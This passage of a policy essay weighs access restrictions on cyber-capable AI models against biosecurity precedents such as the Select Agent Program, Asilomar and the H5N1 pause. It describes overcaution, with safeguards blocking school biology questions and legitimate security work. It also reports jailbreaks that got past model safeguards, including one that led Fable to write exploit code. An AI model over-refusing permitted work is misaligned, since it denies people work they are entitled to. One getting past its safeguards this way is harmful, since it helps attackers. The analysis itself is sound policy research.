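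Checks on behaviour may work better than checks at sign-up. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut, and Anthropic can't measure harvesting it fails to detect. Even so, a reduction of this size would be a major success if it lasts once the laboratories harvesting the data adapt.

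Mythos-class models were nearly absent from Anthropic's September misuse report, but this shouldn't be credited to vetting. Claude Fable was just as rare in the report, though it had been open to the public since June.

### Can public models find the same flaws?

Keeping attackers away from Mythos Preview achieves little if they can do the same work with another model. Three security companies tested other models on flaws that Mythos had found and Anthropic had made public. All three sell products or services for finding flaws, so they had a commercial interest in the results.

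In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes the tests by Aisle, in which the company isolated the code containing each flaw and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only one model explained it fully, and another labeled the code safe.

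After publication, a reader suggested also showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Aisle tested six models three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Some of them would apparently have reported a flaw in either version, so the perfect score on the original is less impressive than it looks.

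False alarms matter even more in a complete program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (blocks of code that each do one job), and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that finds all ten but wrongly flags two-thirds of the others would produce 6,660 false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower, because most sound code looks less suspicious than code whose flaw has just been fixed. Fort accepts that other software must filter the results, and that the tests do not show open models can find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

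Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a test of two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc gave them files containing known flaws in five pieces of software and let each model try three times. Both models found the flaws in FreeBSD and Botan, an encryption library, every time. Only Opus found the OpenBSD flaw, and neither fully reproduced the flaws in the other two programs. Vidoc did not try to reproduce the complete attack on FreeBSD that Mythos had built.

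Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion. Semgrep asked five models, including the two that Vidoc used, to find the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in whole files. In 80 attempts, the models never gave a completely correct answer, and they named the right function as their main finding only three times. They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function that contained the flaw.

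The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much depends on the set-up.

| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One function (Semgrep) | Recognised in 8 of 8 attempts | Fully explained in 1 of 8, partly in 7 |
| A whole file at once (Semgrep) | Right function in 7 of 8, but only after a wrong first answer | Missed in 8 of 8 |
| A file that the model first divided into sections (Vidoc) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |

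Aisle and Semgrep got different results mainly because Aisle had already done most of the searching for its models. Recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than searching for it. Vidoc succeeded even though its models, like Semgrep's, started with whole files. It had the model plan how to divide each file, assigned a separate agent to each section, and let the agents consult the rest of the program. An attacker could automate a similar process, so Semgrep's results from a single simple prompt probably understate what public models can do.

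Vidoc still chose files that it knew contained flaws, and it reports that scanning each file cost less than $30. A large program may have 100,000 files, so scanning all of them could cost up to $3 million. An attacker could save money by starting with the most promising files, but might miss the flaw. Restricting Mythos may therefore have made attacks slower and more expensive without making them impossible.

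Vidoc's results show that Mythos was not the only model able to find these flaws. But Vidoc's models were also hosted, so the results do not show that an attacker could find the flaws with a model outside any provider's control.

The tests provide less evidence about building attacks, where the gap seems to be larger. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a forum post by a writer with a background in penetration testing, concludes that Mythos was substantially ahead in finding and exploiting flaws but not in most other security skills. Semgrep's founder, who thinks public models could not easily replicate Mythos, was glad that companies were restricting access for the time being (Semgrep's *Mythos*).

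Mythos was not the best at finding every type of flaw. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues tested it on a common type that lets a user open somebody else's records by changing a reference number. Of the flaws it reported, 80% were real, but it found only 20 of the 144 known flaws. Anthropic's restriction would therefore give defenders little advantage with flaws of this type.

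### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker who doesn't want a provider to see what they are doing needs an open-weight model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cybersecurity at the time, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks on computer networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

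Other estimates measure general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took open models' scores on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| What the estimate compares | Open-weight model | Delay |
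|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |

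Kimi's delay grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open model. The figure rises daily until somebody releases one, so an estimate made just after a major release will make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are. Raschka also counts only closed models that have been released publicly. A company may have had the same capability in private for months, or given it to selected partners, in which case the true delay is longer.

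A model only a few months behind the leader can still be much less capable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even if the delay gets shorter.

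Open models can also take longer to match a sudden advance. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before Mythos Preview, but AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports that caution. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never built an attack that took full control, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

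Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed.

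### Removing hacking material from an open model

Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

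The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. This is probably because much of this skill comes from learning to program well.

The change also had less effect on attackers because they could instead download DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. Moonshot's decision would matter more if other developers did the same, or if its model were well ahead of other open ones. One advantage of its approach over an identity check is that honest users do not have to prove anything, though they lose some help with legitimate security work.

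### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting Mythos barely delayed attackers who wanted to recognise a flaw in a short piece of code, because cheap models could already do that. It probably made attackers spend more money and sort through more false alarms when searching large programs. AISI's estimate suggests a delay of four to seven months for cyber skills in general, which would have put the arrival of a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

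Open models seem to take longer to catch up at building complete attacks. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview and was still far behind, so the restriction delayed attackers who relied on open models by more than three months. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability, but Moonshot said it was still behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws. Repeating the assessment on the same 41 flaws would show how much of the gap remained.

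None of these estimates applies to biology, as AISI says of its own results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, so an attacker may get an answer from it that a closed model would refuse. We can't tell from a delay measured on computer attacks whether that answer would help in a laboratory.

With the providers' consent, a government institute could measure how often the wrong people get in by sending fictitious applicants to verified access programmes, as Findley and his colleagues did with company-formation firms. It could randomly vary how suspicious the applicants looked and count how many were approved. If none of 200 suspicious applicants got in, the true approval rate for similar people would probably be below 1.5%. The trial would not cover leaks by approved users, so providers would also have to report any unauthorised access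 they discovered.

Testers could measure how well open models substitute for restricted ones by giving both the same budget and the same complete programs with unpublished flaws. They should count flaws found, false alarms and working attacks, and repeat the test whenever a strong open model appears. If an open model matches the restricted one, they should measure the delay from the day the first partners received the restricted model. Comparing that delay with how long hospitals and other users took to install repairs would show whether the restriction lasted long enough to protect them.

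## What controls and professional norms have achieved in dual-use biology

Access restrictions and professional norms should both work better in biology than with AI tools. An attacker can download a substitute for a restricted AI model but not a live culture of anthrax bacteria. Only a limited number of laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, and biologists who work on the same pathogen often know each other. A measure that failed even under these conditions probably won't work for AI, and one that succeeded may have depended on them.

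### How the Select Agent Program works

The United States controls the most dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Select agents are the viruses, bacteria and toxins on an official list of severe threats to people, animals or plants.

Congress passed the first select agent law in 1996 because it worried about how easily people could obtain these agents, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. That law mainly covered transfers between laboratories. When somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the government still had no systematic record of which laboratories held anthrax, according to the National Academies. Congress then restricted who could handle select agents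 and made laboratories register the ones they kept.

If a university microbiologist wants to study plague, her university must register with the program and accept inspections. The FBI checks whether anything in her past legally bars her, such as a serious criminal conviction or involvement in terrorism. Because plague is in Tier 1, the most dangerous class of agents, the university must also judge whether she is reliable and keep watching for warning signs, a duty the government added in 2012.

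The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with active security assessments. The program denied access to 18 people that year. The number of refusals does not show whether few dangerous people apply because they expect to fail the check, or whether the check misses most of them.

Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, but they reported 273 releases, which are accidents such as spills or exposures. None caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. The people who passed the check were apparently honest but still made mistakes, and protective equipment and safe working methods had to limit the consequences.

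Controls and professional norms sometimes fail. In 2015, the US Army discovered that one of its laboratories had for years been sending out live anthrax samples that it believed were dead. The staff who prepared them had permission to work with anthrax, so stricter vetting would not have helped. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would revise the rules for proving that a sample is harmless. The Scientist reports that in 2017 government auditors also found safety lapses and a lack of independent oversight in the program.

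The United States has had no comparable anthrax attack since 2001. This is weak evidence that the program works, because such attacks were also very rare when the rules were looser.

An earlier attack provides better evidence that access matters. *Pathogen Security* lists a failed anthrax attack in Tokyo in 1993 among the events that increased concern about bioterrorism. The cult responsible, Aum Shinrikyo, had money and a trained virologist, but genetic tests later showed that it had released a vaccine strain almost harmless to people. A dangerous strain might have made the attack deadly, though the cult also made other mistakes.

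### What the rules cost research

*Pathogen Security* also describes a warning from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules could hold back research on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable. Dias and colleagues (2010) tested part of this idea by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. For comparison, they counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

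Researchers found that the number of papers and scientists in anthrax and Ebola research grew after 2002, more organisations worked together, and the work did not become concentrated in a few powerful institutions. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues about Ebola and fewer about anthrax, though joint anthrax papers declined only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Turnover among scientists also rose, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers.

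The largest change was in research output per dollar, which CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) reports as the number of papers per million dollars of American funding.

| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Dias and colleagues estimate that select agent research became two to five times as expensive. Some of the increase probably had other causes, since *Klebsiella* research became more expensive too. Had they followed the same trend as *Klebsiella*, anthrax research would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars and Ebola research about 9. By that measure, anthrax research cost roughly 3.7 times as much as it otherwise would have, and Ebola research roughly 1.5 times as much.

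Even these lower figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. The government spent far more on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and a sudden rise in funding can reduce papers per dollar for years while laboratories buy equipment and hire staff. The researchers also could not match individual grants to papers. The rules probably made research more expensive, but the increase in spending more than covered the added cost, and a field without such an increase might have shrunk.

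### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax at an Army laboratory in Maryland, sent them and acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

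The FBI's case relied partly on genetics. Its investigators concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after. They then investigated everyone with access to the flask and ruled out everyone but Ivins.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic link between the spores and the flask weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from the flask but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations could have arisen independently elsewhere. The Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not review the other police evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt. The Justice Department maintained that genetic tracing had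 given investigators a critical lead.

If the FBI was right, the attacker had a job that required access to anthrax, and vetting also failed to identify him afterwards. According to CBS News, the Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not have to do a periodic recheck until 2009. It withdrew his access to the strain used in the letters only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. The reliability checks for Tier 1 agents are meant to catch such a person earlier, but they depend on colleagues and managers noticing and reporting warning signs.

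The case also shows the value of records. Without a register of anthrax stocks, the FBI had to demand samples from laboratories around the world. Its instructions were imprecise, so laboratories prepared the samples differently, which limited what investigators could conclude from comparing them. Ivins supplied samples from his own stocks, and one of those samples was disputed. Access records also helped clear an innocent scientist, Steven Hatfill. Investigators had publicly identified him as a person of interest but eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

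An AI provider's logs are more useful than records of who could open a laboratory freezer, because they show what approved customers did as well as who had access, though the provider may not have years to investigate.

### Screening DNA orders

The select agent rules also cover some synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the rules apply to whole viral genomes but not to shorter dangerous sequences. Companies that make DNA to order have developed their own checks, which partly fill this gap.

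A scientist typically orders DNA by sending a manufacturer its sequence, the string of letters that represents the genetic code. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist examines the order and may ask how the customer plans to use the DNA. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether the order fits their work. An order for part of a virus might make sense from a vaccine laboratory but not from a new customer with a residential address.

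Several large DNA synthesis companies agreed on common rules for screening orders in 2009, but many countries leave screening voluntary. When researchers placed test orders, most of the sellers they approached supplied material that effective screening should have stopped. An attacker needs only one careless seller, and a company that screens thoroughly may lose customers to less careful competitors.

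In 2024, the US government published a framework that required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised. Governments could make screening compulsory for every seller, which would do more than asking the most careful companies to become stricter. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) include screening in the prevention chapter of *Deterrence by Resilience*, but they evidently don't expect prevention to be enough, since later chapters cover detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers and responding.

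### Asilomar and the H5N1 pause

A government can learn from a register which pathogens a laboratory has, but the scientists there know much more about what they plan to do with them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre (2010) argues that biosecurity may be impossible without scientists' cooperation, and that their norms may therefore have to change. It notes that physicists became much less open about their work after the discovery of nuclear fission.

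The best-known attempt by biologists to restrain themselves began in July 1974. A group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

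In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

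The pause lasted only about seven months, but the guidelines are still in use after 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits them with establishing the safety framework for much of today's research. It proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to be careful and that a funder can make the agreement last. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference is not evidence that norms stop malicious people.

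The next major pause came after the experiments that caused alarm had already been done. In 2011, news emerged that teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to about a year.

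The researchers seem to have kept their promise, but both teams had already finished their experiments and published the results during the pause. A US advisory board had first recommended leaving out important details, then reversed its position. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it didn't keep the new knowledge from anyone. When it ended, researchers who depended on US funding had to wait longer than others, until the US government set its conditions.

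### From voluntary pauses to a funding ban

In 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It allowed the funding again in 2017 under a new review process. In May 2024, it published a broader policy that combined its rules for dual-use research with those for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Universities would identify risky projects, and the most dangerous ones would also need review by a federal department.

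That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than a year.

The United States Government (2026) published the replacement on 20 July 2026. The new policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing certain results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if those results could seriously harm society. A project that might meet the definition can go ahead only after an independent body reviews it and the funding agency approves it. The older rules focused on listed pathogens, but the new policy applies to any biological agent.

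Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls under the policy. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy does not generally prohibit research done purely on a computer, and its funding ban does not apply to privately funded work. But universities that receive federal money must report risky research that others pay for.

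One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to explain how they will apply it, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review process, which they had apparently not done by early December.

Scientists on both sides of the debate have criticised the policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could prove too permissive or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general.

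According to the same article, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But research that made it resistant to more drugs could still do great harm, and the number of suspended projects doesn't show how many involved such a risk.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Training can reduce accidents, but it does not address deliberate misuse of published results. The government's approach has a different weakness, because vague definitions and severe penalties will probably lead cautious universities to avoid harmless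 projects as well as dangerous ones.

### Codes of conduct and education

Codes of conduct are aimed at far more scientists than a moratorium is. Chinese, American and international scientific institutions developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines together in 2021. Under the ten principles in the guidelines, for example, scientists should consider how others could misuse their work, and institutions should provide training and oversight. The guidelines are voluntary, and each institution decides how to put them into practice.

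It is hard to find evidence that such codes change what scientists do. An institution may adopt one because its staff already care about biosecurity, and a laboratory can display the principles without changing its experiments. An institution could test a code by giving it to some of its laboratories first and comparing how many risky proposals each group identifies.

Scientists can follow a norm only if they know about it. In the 2000s, the researchers Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert held seminars with life scientists in several countries. They found that few participants had thought much about how their work might help someone make a weapon or knew much about the treaty that bans biological weapons.

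In a survey of American life scientists published in 2009 by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15% of respondents said they had changed their behaviour because of concerns about misuse, for example by avoiding a project or being more careful about what they shared. But fewer than a quarter of the scientists invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey also could not show whether the changes made anyone safer.

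Studies of biosecurity education mostly measure students' knowledge or beliefs before and after a course. They can show that teaching increases awareness, but the workplace trials of phishing training suggest that better knowledge may have little effect on behaviour. No large trial seems to have measured whether biosecurity education reduces accidents or leads scientists to abandon dangerous experiments.

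The July 2026 policy could help test whether training teaches researchers to recognise dangerous research. It requires universities with federal life sciences funding to provide this training every year and to keep records of who has complied. Judging the training by these records alone would repeat the mistake of judging a course by how many people finish it. But the policy also allows the review body to audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers deny that their work is risky. The government could randomly assign universities to different courses and compare how often auditors find mistakes in each group's statements.

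### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Known organisms build their proteins and DNA mainly from one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not attack it, so it could spread widely.

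In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these dangers and asked others not to create mirror organisms unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of them had an interest in doing the research themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her work towards a mirror cell. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community then took up the issue, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

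*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the synthetic biologist John Glass said almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. It is harder to agree on where research should stop before that point. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could lead to better medicines, but learning to make more complicated ones could also bring scientists closer to a mirror organism.

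By June 2026, some scientists were campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror life research (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). The following month, the United States included the creation of mirror organisms among the work it barred from federal funding. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against such research by September, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

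It is too early to call this norm a success, because most laboratories give up very little by promising not to do something they cannot yet do. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The norm will face a harder test when a laboratory can create a mirror organism and expects to gain money or prestige from it. The scientists did act at a better time than the flu researchers, though, because they raised the alarm before anyone had published instructions.

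### Why some norms held

The pauses worked under similar conditions. Few people had the skills and equipment to break them, and enough of those people agreed that the danger was serious. Many relied on the same funders, and colleagues could learn about their work through papers and conferences. Codes of conduct apply to a much larger group with less in common.

| | People who could break the norm | Shared funders | Visibility to colleagues | Agreement on the danger |
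|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar pause | Few | Many relied on NIH | High | Enough to support a pause |
| H5N1 pause | Few | Many relied on US money | High | Divided, but enough for a temporary pause |
| Codes of conduct | Most life scientists | Many different ones | Varies | Broad principles only |
| Mirror life | Very few, and none yet able to finish | Some | Fairly high | Strong on organisms, weaker on earlier research |
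| Ordinary use of AI tools | Anyone with access | None | Low | Weak |

These few cases cannot show which condition mattered most, because the successful pauses had nearly all of them. Shared funding probably did the most to make norms last. Scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, and decades later NIH could still use its funding to enforce them on people who had never attended.

Ordinary AI users meet almost none of these conditions. The company that hosts a model can partly take the place of colleagues and funders, because it can monitor users' requests and close their accounts.

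Professional security testers are more like the biologists than the general public is. They belong to a smaller community and may need approval from the same few companies to use the strongest models. They are therefore more likely to follow a norm against testing systems without permission than the public is to follow a general appeal to use AI responsibly.

The companies developing the most capable models are also few enough to watch one another, but they compete for customers and have no common funder to enforce an agreement. NIH could have withheld a grant from a laboratory that ignored the Asilomar rules, but when Moonshot removed hacking material from its own model's training data, it had no comparable power over DeepSeek.

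## What restrictions cost legitimate users, and who decides

In November 2026, a software developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security problems in a product he was working on. It found a simple oversight that took one line to fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for verified access, but in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) he objects to handing over a passport, letting Anthropic keep his data and waiting several working days for a possible refusal. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked that the fix worked.

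The developer complains that criminals don't have to ask for approval, and Anthropic's own research partly supports him. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They judge that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself, and accept that it can also help defenders. They defend the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start, during which vetted partners found more than 10,000 flaws. By November, attackers could download a model with similar skills, while the developer still needed approval to use Claude.

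We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the developer never said which Claude model he was using. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits people to do security research on systems they own or operate. But nothing in a request proves who owns the code, so a filter can block work that the rules allow.

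### How often safeguards block harmless work

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. It said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Some of the blocked requests may have been dangerous, so this figure is not an error rate. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The Register asked for figures on refusals.

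The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If every session had a 5% chance of an intervention, someone with 20 sessions a week would have a 64% chance of at least one that week. If the interventions mostly affected biologists, they could hardly use the model, while other people would rarely notice the interventions.

A small test of the launch version suggests that biologists did bear much of the burden. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used Claude Code to ask Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exams, 15 in each of eight subjects.

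| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered all 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes that Fable's safeguards blocked. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the testers included. But the safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology, which suggests they were triggered more by the subject than by the danger. The questions tested knowledge rather than programming, so the block rate of zero for computer security doesn't show that programmers had no trouble.

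Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it chose to block almost all biology questions at launch because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous requests can look like medical research because scientists sometimes have to grow a pathogen to protect people from it, as when they make a live vaccine. Anthropic preferred releasing the model with a crude filter to withholding it from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better filter. That was a reasonable choice between the two, but Anthropic could also have given verified biologists access from the first day, and in August it was still promising to do so.

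A blocked request usually goes to a weaker Claude model, so the user gets a worse answer instead of none. In the exam test, however, Claude Code returned an error, and an error like that can halt a longer automated task.

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. It reported in August that Fable 5 was switching to a weaker model for biology about 85% less often. If that reduction applied evenly to school biology, the filters would now block about two of the 15 exam questions, which anyone could check by repeating the test. The filters still block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology.

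Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. The number fell partly because Anthropic began letting the public model search for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them. The filter may therefore have become less strict without becoming much better at distinguishing defenders from attackers.

Both figures are relative, so they don't show how many harmless requests Anthropic still blocks out of every thousand. To find out, outside experts could judge a random sample of blocked requests and report the results by profession. They would also have to check what gets through, since any company can reduce false alarms by blocking less.

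### People whom verification leaves out

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes a better experience than the developer's. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted Van de Meer, an independent security researcher, in September, during a session in which he had planned no offensive work. Anthropic approved him after he showed a government photo ID, described his work, and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. He thinks the restriction is right and says he would have worried more without it.

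His blog dates from 2003, so he had plenty to show. An equally honest newcomer may have nothing Anthropic can check. Under the stricter rules Anthropic introduced in October, a penetration tester who works alone would have to found a company and wait until it was a year old. Two partners with a new firm face the same wait, however skilled they are.

People without an accepted identity document can't apply, so even figures on rejected applicants would not show how many honest people the document requirement excludes.

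Restrictions can also exclude users by country. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company said it was working with the US government to admit others. Attackers can reach a hospital in Nairobi or one in Boston over the internet. If both hospitals run the same software, and the Boston hospital's supplier finds a flaw and publishes a fix, both benefit. But perhaps nobody with early access is checking the software that only Kenyan hospitals use.

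### Identity papers and retained data

Some organisations are eligible but can't accept the conditions. Van de Meer reports that the programme excluded customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store what they send. These customers tend to have the most confidential data. Banks and hospitals are among the organisations that most need to find their flaws early.

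Retained requests can reveal a product's weaknesses, so Cornelißen advises teams to involve their privacy and security officers before they apply for access. He suggests that an open model on their own computers may be better for sensitive analysis. Identity documents create a separate risk, because a leak would hurt the honest people who passed the check.

Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse. It worked with more than 100 customers on its plan to let them store the data themselves. Automated systems would still look for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. Anthropic began phasing this in for business customers in autumn 2026.

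The arrangement resolves most of a bank's objections, since Anthropic's employees would not normally read its requests. It works less well when a customer intends harm, because that company would be reviewing its own requests. It also does little for the developer in November, who was worried about his passport as well as his data.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The companies have so far made most of these decisions themselves. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the US government to examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and the framework was still incomplete in late June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

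Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

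Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview had worried officials since April. A jailbreak within days of launch gave them some reason to fear that attackers would soon find more. But a rule based on nationality was a poor remedy, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warned that companies might need controls based on users' nationality, which would add another identity check.

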